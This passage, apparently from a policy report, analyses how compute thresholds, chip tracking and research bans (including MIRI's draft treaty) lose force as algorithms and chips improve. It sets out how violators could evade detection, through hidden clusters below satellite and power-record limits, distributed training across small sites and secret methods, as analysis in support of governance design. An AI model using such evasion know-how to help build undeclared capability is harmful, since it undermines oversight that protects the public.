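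If training a dangerous AI took at least 10²⁴ FLOP, that requirement would not protect anyone for long, since thousands of companies could already pay for it. A minimum of 10²⁶ would restrict training to governments and large companies today, but better hardware could make it affordable for a small business in a few decades. At 10²⁸, training on ordinary chips would never cost less than a few million dollars, which would keep out individuals and most criminals but not a determined state or a medium-sized company. The number of possible developers would stay small enough for governments to watch them all indefinitely only if the minimum were around 10³⁰ or higher.

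Such a high minimum would still protect a settlement only until someone released or stole a trained model. Running the model would also have to be expensive, or anyone with a copy could use it. A human-level system that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs two or three H100s, which together rent for about $7 an hour. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it needs 250, for about $690 an hour, which is too expensive for most hobbyists but cheap for a criminal group with a profitable plan. At 10²¹ FLOP/s it would need 2.5 million, which nobody could hide. Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and thinks it unlikely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

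The evidence therefore supports premise 2 but does not prove it. Anyone relying on a high floor has to hope that the brain is a misleading example, or that nobody finds a learning method nearly as good as the brain's. Such a method could go undiscovered for decades, and a government might reasonably use that time. But the government could not know how long it had, because a single published discovery might cut the computing required a thousandfold.

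## How long controls on computing power hold as costs fall

Governments could control AI chips today because the chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and large numbers of them use enough power to be noticed. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacked memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new chip.

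*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. They would draw about 100 megawatts, so their owner would need a very large power connection and a building that is easy to spot in satellite images.

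Controls on computing power depend on a dangerous system needing a lot of hardware. As the amount needed falls, a government has to find smaller buildings and watch more owners.

### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several reasons for using one. Training compute is easy to estimate before a run and can be checked afterward, and a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the article recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

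The European Union generally requires a developer whose model exceeds its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce the model's risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities are comparable. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 51*. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

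New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law, which adds independent audits, takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

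These laws require developers to disclose information and manage risks, so a model below the threshold mostly escapes scrutiny. None of the laws limits training compute itself.

Politicians can also repeal or block a computing threshold long before technical progress makes it useless. The first one in force was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have set another.

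In Europe, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

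Raising the threshold makes sense if its purpose is to identify the most advanced models, which use more computing every year. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the European figure this way. But a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, because developers need less computing each year to reach that ability, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

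### How quickly a control wears out

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes S H100-equivalents today, meaning hardware as fast as that many H100s, and that better algorithms divide this number by g every year. After t years, training takes S / gᵗ. If a control fails below some size B, it stops working when S / gᵗ = B, which gives

t = ln(S/B) / ln(g)

Koopmanschap and Barten call B the enforcement breaking point. The table gives t for a system that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Of the three values of g, 3 is close to the usual estimate for pre-training, 10 is a likely rate for catch-up progress, and 1.5 is closer to the slow rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs.

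| Size at which a control might fail, in H100-equivalents | Years at g = 1.5 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about the limit of reliable satellite detection) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 (a load of about 1 megawatt) | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 (fits in a 12-metre container) | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 16 (MIRI's limit for unmonitored owners) | 21.6 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| One third (a high-end gaming card) | 31.1 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

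How long a control lasts depends less on the starting point than on the rate of progress, as does the wait until a capability becomes affordable. With 3-fold progress a year (g = 3), a system ten times larger would add only 2.1 years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would make the control last 2.7 times as long.

The formula assumes that someone trains the system from scratch instead of copying it, and that progress is steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would shorten every figure in the middle column by 1.8 years, perhaps with little warning.

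*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a smaller cluster can usually do the work of a slightly larger one if it runs for slightly longer. Someone willing to train for three times as long needs a third of the chips, so at g = 3 the control fails a year earlier.

The longest times are the least certain, because nobody knows whether progress would continue at the same rate for such small training runs. A single gaming card might also lack the memory to train the system, even if it could do the arithmetic.

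### Better chips and smaller buildings

A count of H100-equivalents measures computing speed, so a given count represents the same speed even as chips improve. But with better chips, that speed takes fewer of them, less electricity and a smaller building. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) finds that the power consumption of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled only about every 15 years, while their performance has grown much faster.

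This makes satellite detection fail earlier than in the table, because a facility's visibility to satellites depends on its power and cooling. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed to train the system falls by a factor of 1.4 × g each year. It would drop from 100 megawatts to 10 in 3.1, 1.6 or 0.9 years, compared with 5.7, 2.1 or 1.0 in the table. These shorter times apply only to someone who can get the newest chips. If a government tracked every new chip, a violator would have to use old ones.

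Cheaper chips also let more people own hardware near a legal limit. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000 four years later.

### MIRI's version of the argument

Scher and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress would undermine their proposed treaty. They estimate that the minimum size of cluster a government must monitor shrinks by two-thirds every year. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips.

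Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. A banned run would take nearly five years on 16 unmonitored H100s, but the owner could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days without asking for approval. As algorithms improve, the same 16 chips could train a more capable model each year.

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit total training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At g = 3, that thousandfold difference amounts to 6.3 years of progress. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. If the highest limits are right today, they would have to fall to MIRI's level within about six years.

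### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask which part of an agreement on AI hardware would fail first. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities under control, preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and detecting existing hidden chips.

To prevent escape, a government would move every AI chip into a monitored facility. Inspectors and cameras would watch the chips, instruments would measure power use and network traffic, and auditors would rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, they could cut its power. Monitoring gets more expensive as the threshold falls and more owners become able to violate it, but it doesn't stop working at any particular size, since inspectors watch each chip individually.

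Preventing uncontrolled acquisition of chips depends on there being few suppliers. Authorities would track each new chip from the factory to its final location, refuse most transfers outside the tracking system and halt production at any factory they could not track. If a dangerous AI system needed very few chips, simpler factories might eventually be able to make enough. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect even those factories to be easier to find than the small data centres that used their chips.

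Detection fails first because it is the only task that involves chips the authorities don't already know about. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres locates only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

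Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and a determined government could trace more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is ten times as many as the system in the table needs today, though a single owner is very unlikely to have all of them.

Satellites can find large facilities mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks too big for the building. At 1,000 H100s the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use, and at 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

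Electricity records have a similar limit. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A facility with 100 H100s uses about 0.1 megawatts, no more than many ordinary businesses.

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is approximate. It comes from one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites by combining satellite images with informants and sales records. But it applies only when owners aren't trying to hide their sites. If an owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

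Their view of the other two tasks may be optimistic. They assume governments will agree to inspections, and do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after a violation. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He also notes that chip-monitoring methods are still at an early stage and would have to withstand attacks by a state.

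If authorities could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, and old chips would eventually fail. This is the best reason to think that an agreement could outlast the times in the table. But a hidden cluster that is too small to be dangerous at the start may not stay that way. At g = 3, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be big enough to train the dangerous system after 4.2 years. Delaying the agreement would also make the initial search harder, since the total computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year.

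### Training across many small sites

A limit on the size of each cluster works only if nobody can combine many small ones. Ordinary training makes combining them hard because the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training needs less communication. In one common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally.

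If distributed training worked perfectly, someone could replace a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 6,250 sites of 16 H100s each, all within MIRI's limit. Organising that many sites in secret would be extremely difficult. But after four years of algorithmic progress at g = 3, they would need only about 77 sites. Distributed training therefore weakens a size limit most once better algorithms have reduced the hardware needed.

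Developers might lose a lot of efficiency by training over slow connections, and these numbers don't include that loss. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and he considers this kind of progress hard to reverse.

Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which would help if each site had to hold a full copy of a large model, but the limit would become less effective if dangerous models got smaller. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but then they would have to monitor more people. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though Barnett expects that a competent adversary might avoid detection.

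### Fixed thresholds, falling thresholds and other rules

A government can respond to erosion by leaving the threshold where it is. This gives companies a stable rule and keeps the number of regulated developers manageable. It also gives governments the preparation time that Heim and Pilz hope for, provided the biggest spenders reach a dangerous ability first. But at g = 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ after 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold can miss efficient models with dangerous abilities. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above the threshold every year, including some that are no longer remarkable.

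*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example of what goes wrong if a government lowers the threshold instead. A hundred high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s, so to enforce a threshold of a few dozen AI chips, authorities would have to make sure nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which shops sell to the public. Such small amounts may also fall within the monitoring methods' margin of error. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

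*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of computing power monitored must either grow over time or be large from the start. MIRI chose the second option, setting a low limit from the start. This avoids repeated negotiations over tightening the limit, at least for some years, but it would ban training runs as large as some that developers have already done without catastrophe. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both several times MIRI's limit.

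Some rules depend on who the developer is. New York's revenue test puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, and it doesn't become less effective when algorithms improve, so it is a reasonable way to supervise the industry leaders. But it is a poor way to stop an ability from spreading beyond them, because it doesn't identify dangerous models. A well-funded new company with few sales would escape the extra duties, as would a small developer that matched last year's best model.

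Regulating by capability could cover dangerous models however little computing they took to train, but a regulator usually has to test a model after someone has trained it. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can reliably translate a score into a level of risk. If a test reveals a catastrophic ability, deleting the model may not be enough, because there is no reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

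Regulators also have to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities. Testing every model would be impractical, so they would probably still use training compute to choose. The European Union combines the two methods. Recital 111 of its AI Act calls for benchmarks to supplement a compute threshold that changes over time. The European Commission can designate a less expensive model as risky, but it first has to learn that the model exists. That is fairly easy when a company sells the model openly and much harder when a small group trains it in private.

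## Proposals to stop progress in chips and algorithms

Controls on computing power become less effective over time because dangerous AI needs less hardware every year, so some people want to stop that decline instead of repeatedly tightening the controls. They would not have to stop it completely. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, a system that needs 100,000 H100s today would fit within MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips after about eight years. At 1.2-fold progress a year, that would take about 48 years.

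Governments could try to stop progress in chips, algorithms, or both. The table shows how long the cost of training a system would then take to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. It assumes that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year unless someone stops it.

| What stops | Years if algorithms otherwise improve 3-fold a year | Years if they otherwise improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 2.6 |
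| Chips | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Algorithms | 17 | 17 |
| Both | Never | Never |

Stopping chips alone would gain less than two years. Unfortunately, chips are much easier to stop than algorithms.

### A few expensive factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern (2012) argues that states could halt the improvement of chips by controlling a small number of factories. The essay is about delaying brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Estimates of the speed required range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, so emulation depends heavily on better chips. Gwern tries to show only that a delay would be feasible, not that it would be good.

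Chip factories have become more expensive with each generation. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC expected to spend over $26 billion on one it planned to start in 2015. At that rate, the cost doubles about every four years. Few companies can afford to keep building them. About 20 manufacturers made chips at the old 130-nanometre scale, but only five did so at 20 to 22 nanometres.

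Gwern argues that chips are cheap because companies make them in enormous quantities, so if regulation drove production into many small factories, chips would become expensive, which is what the regulator wants. A full-sized factory would be hard to hide, since it needs tens of megawatts of power and miles of pipes for ultrapure water.

Factories are also easy to disrupt. In December 2010, the power supply to a Toshiba memory factory dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The factory needed two days to recover, and world output of flash memory for the quarter fell by 7.5%. Gwern concludes that a state could stop production. Terrorists probably could not, because factories are easy to guard against small groups and could install their own power plants after the first attack on the electricity grid.

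The political side of the plan looks much weaker. Gwern thought it very unlikely that China would agree to it, since the Chinese government depends on economic growth and sees international agreements as biased against it. He also did not expect anyone to bomb chip factories to delay AI. The United States had a clearer reason to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets built nuclear weapons, and chose not to. Anthony Berglas proposed banning the production of faster computers but later gave up on the idea because he no longer thought it would work.

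Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes limiting how densely companies can pack transistors. His reasons are energy use and "computational sufficiency", the idea that society should have as much computing power as it needs and no more. The limit would block the main long-run source of cheaper computing. But he also hopes it would reduce costs and open the industry to new companies. If new companies did enter, governments would have more chipmakers to watch.

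MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for chips. It would let the treaty's governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand a little, but would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. The treaty would also ban research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, partly because efficient chips use less electricity and are therefore easier to hide.

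Members could normally sell chips to each other, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that acquired a whole supply chain could leave the treaty and keep making them.

Costs could still fall under a freeze on chip technology. Nvidia could cut its margins, programmers could use existing chips more efficiently, and companies could keep adding to the world's stock of chips unless it was capped. The freeze also would not affect models whose weights are already public.

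### MIRI's ban on research

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and put any cluster faster than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

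Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, but only two years with 8-bit numbers at 50% of peak speed. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a cluster of this size is typical of a well-funded university laboratory.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them have public weights. Nobody can stop people from running the models with public weights, but the limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

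The treaty would restrict research on chips, on better training methods for general-purpose AI, and on methods for training across many small sites. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

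Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about the steady decline in the computing AI needs and the risk of another jump like the Transformer. They also worry that someone will succeed with an approach other than deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that current AI depends on. Such an approach might need so little computing that limits on chips would be useless.

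### Checking what researchers do

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, because the only evidence may be a few people thinking and running small experiments. For verification, Scher and colleagues rely on the fact that few people have the right skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge.

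American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on banned topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that could easily return to such work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Offering researchers other work also has a precedent. In 1994, several governments set up a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

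Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research. If the code for a declared training run contains an unfamiliar method, someone must have developed it. The technical body would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would notice if the same amount of computing began to produce better models. These checks would catch a method only once someone used it in a declared run, so they would miss a group that kept its method secret until it was ready to build something dangerous.

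A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the governing council unanimously approved the inspection. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But intelligence agencies can find a large building much more easily than they can learn of a new idea.

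The treaty would have no end date, and meeting the conditions for lifting its restrictions could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift them once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation.

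A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let the coalition disable them. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

### How much computing a discovery takes

If discovering new training methods took a lot of computing, governments might not need to ban research, because limiting chips would slow it enough. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He helped draft the treaty, so he had some stake in the answer.

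He listed 36 innovations in pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half the innovations would have been possible if nobody could have used more computing than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s at once, which is half of what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

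The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly less than the nanochat run that cost $73. They ran on a machine with eight chips from 2016, which together were about as fast as a single RTX 4090 gaming card. So the Transformer, the most important innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' account of algorithmic progress, would have been well within every limit in MIRI's treaty except the ban on research.

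Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same mathematics and nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A limit on cluster size might have prevented it, but a limit on total operations would not have.

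Barnett's estimates may understate or overstate the computing needed to discover an innovation. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work on which an innovation depended, and later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more computing than they show. They also exclude post-training and the secret methods of closed companies. But the researchers had plenty of computing and little reason to use less. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

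Counting innovations also treats a minor improvement as equal to the Transformer. If a few discoveries produced most of the progress, losing half of the innovations could eliminate very little of it or nearly all of it. Barnett suggests that future work should measure how much computing each innovation saves.

The largest gains depend on scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might miss them. But the Transformer's advantage was visible even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest runs, and researchers needed large runs mainly to learn how much it would grow. This suggests that limiting the size of experiments would hinder testing ideas more than inventing them, at least for some of the most valuable ones.

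Discoveries also require increasing amounts of computing. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. If this continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett accepts that limits near those levels might slow progress. But part of the growth may have occurred only because researchers had more chips and used them.

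The disagreement comes down to how much research slows when computing is scarce. Suppose, as a simplification, that

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × (computing for experiments)^a

where the number of researchers stays the same and a is between 0 and 1. If a treaty cut the computing for experiments 100-fold and a were 0.5, progress would be ten times slower. A system that needs 100,000 H100s would then take 80 years to come within the 16-chip limit, instead of eight. If a were 0.25, it would take 25 years. Barnett's study does not measure a, but cheap discoveries like the Transformer are a reason to think it is low. He concludes that limits on computing would have to come with other measures, such as laws, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

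### Limits that fall after a leak

Any ban on research will probably fail occasionally, so a treaty needs a plan for when someone publishes a forbidden method. A proposal from September 2026 adapts the approach of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. They would then set the limits so that this breakout time was at least two or three years.

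The proposal asks for such a long time because the estimates are very uncertain, and the real time might be only one year. AI models also help build their successors, so the last stage of progress may go faster than the earlier ones. If someone released a powerful open model, governments would lower the limit on how many chips anyone could hold. If someone published a better training method, governments might destroy the weights of the strongest permitted models.

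If the limits keep a violator three years from danger and a violator's methods improve threefold a year, the permitted systems are a factor of 27 short of the dangerous level. If a leak makes public a method that cuts computing needs by a factor of 7.2, one estimate of the Transformer's saving, the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.75 and the breakout time to 1.2 years. To restore the original gap by limiting hardware, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about two H100s, or seven high-end gaming cards.

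After one large leak, the treaty would therefore cover hardware that ordinary people own. Destroying weights would avoid this for a while, but only for models that no one had published or stolen. The proposal calls for destroying some of the strongest closed models at the outset to gain more time. That would be hard to ask of companies that earn most of their money from those models.

The draft treaty already allows the head of the technical body to change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change expires after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and any council member can veto it. These rules protect the public from needless restrictions, but they also make any lasting reduction depend on agreement between rivals. If the United States and China disagreed about how serious a leak was, the old, higher limit would return.

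### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Some people worry that a pause would make AI more dangerous when it ended. If companies stopped training larger models but chips kept improving, they could use all the new hardware at once when training resumed. This is called a hardware overhang. Computing power per dollar is growing 49% a year, so after a five-year pause companies could buy over seven times as much for the same money. Safety researchers would have little time to study the resulting models before stronger ones arrived.

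AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. To qualify, a pause in progress had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and progress then had to return quickly to its earlier trend because an important input had kept improving. The search found no example that fit these criteria well.

The land speed record came closest to catching up with its old trend after an outside event stopped progress. The Second World War halted record attempts in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, which may have delayed the first attempt to use a jet engine.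 Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but technical difficulties with the cables themselves caused that pause.

Gwern describes a similar failure to catch up in the hard-drive industry. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit factories that made a quarter of the world's drives. One storage company paid more per gigabyte for the next two years than it had just before the floods, and prices later fell more slowly than they had in the past. Mergers among manufacturers probably also contributed to this.

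AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people move to other fields during the pause. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for an input, the input improves more slowly too, as AI chips surely would if nobody could use them to train larger models.

These are good reasons not to expect a jump by default, but the survey does not test what would happen if a government fully lifted a ban while investors were still eager. AI companies have much more money at stake than people who race cars, and they would know how to use extra chips. The jump would be smaller under MIRI's treaty than after a pause that restricted only training, because the treaty would also cap chip production and ban better designs.

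Even if nobody lifts the ban, a country could break it by starting a large training run on the chips it uses to run permitted models. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

### What a ban would cost

A research ban would restrict scientific freedom much more than a limit on data centres would. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside the government. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

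The United States also classed cryptography, the science of secret codes, as a weapon under its export rules, which held back civilian use until 1996. AI is more like cryptography than the hydrogen bomb, because companies and universities all over the world already use the relevant knowledge. They would still have that knowledge after a ban, though a ban could prevent some new discoveries.

Separating banned research from permitted research would also be difficult. The draft would prohibit methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build advanced general-purpose systems, while encouraging work on drugs and climate models. But a faster way of doing the same mathematics may help with all of them. The technical body would have to decide many such cases, and if it were cautious, it might ban a lot of harmless work.

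Surveillance of researchers, chips and training runs could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They would also limit inspectors' powers and require several countries to share control. Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks a company could control it. Someone who doubts either claim will see a sure loss of liberty in exchange for protection against a speculative danger.

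People would also lose the benefits of better AI. Existing models could keep running, but a cure that required a more capable general model would have to wait, perhaps for decades. A freeze on ordinary chips would do wider damage. Gwern notes that it would keep cheap processors from poorer countries, and that slower economic growth leads to more deaths.

### Defection and research that needs few chips

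A pause by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no other country did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a global treaty, although they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign one in 2025.

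MIRI therefore describes a gradual path. The two governments would begin by tracking chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they would warn each other about large training runs, and then negotiate binding limits. Restrictions on research would come near the end, which is politically sensible but gives algorithms more time to improve. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the hardware needed for a dangerous system would fall 81-fold during four years of preparation for the ban.

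Military threats might deter a weak country from cheating. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. The United States and China seem much less likely to bomb each other's data centres over a suspected experiment. Between those two countries, the treaty would have to depend mostly on both leaders fearing superintelligence more than falling behind.

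Research outside deep learning would remain a problem even if every government cooperated. The draft treaty lets the technical body extend the ban to other approaches, including AI modelled on the brain. But Scher and colleagues admit that such work might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Those researchers might be neuroscientists who had never worked for an AI company, so nobody would be tracking them.

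If Byrnes is right that a simple brain-like method could run on one gaming card, the research behind it might never show up in electricity records, chip sales or declared training runs. A ban could still delay the method by cutting off funding and publication, and most scientists would probably obey the law. But a single discovery would end the delay, and the authorities might not learn of the method until someone used it.

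## Falling enrichment costs and the limited spread of nuclear weapons

Actors who can afford a dangerous capability may still not acquire it, and nuclear weapons are a useful test case. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and in the 1940s few states could manage the industrial effort needed to produce either. Enrichment later became far cheaper.

### What enrichment costs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, whose atoms split easily and release energy. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power stations generally need 4% to 5%, according to Centrus Energy's *Uranium Enrichment*, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

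Companies measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The number needed depends on how much uranium the customer wants, how enriched it must be, and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. The operator can use less natural uranium by doing more separative work. In an example from Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment*, a kilogram of fuel enriched to 3% takes either 3.8 SWU and 6 kilograms of natural uranium, or 5 SWU and 5.1 kilograms.

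An SWU resembles a FLOP in that it counts work regardless of which machine does it:

cost of enrichment = separative work needed × cost per unit of work

A better enrichment method cannot reduce the separative work needed for a given product, so enrichment has no equivalent of algorithmic efficiency in AI. Its cost can fall only through cheaper machines and lower energy use.

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work. Centrifuges, which spin the gas so that heavier molecules move outwards, use about 50. A year's fuel for a large reactor requires at least 100,000 units. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 100,000 units would cost about $25 million with diffusion and $500,000 with centrifuges.

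The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes an estimate that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant for a small weapons programme. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. By 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

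Centrifuges brought a 50-fold saving over about 20 years, or 1.2-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing needed to train an AI system falls 50-fold in 3.6 years. Governments therefore had much longer to adjust to centrifuges than they may have with AI.

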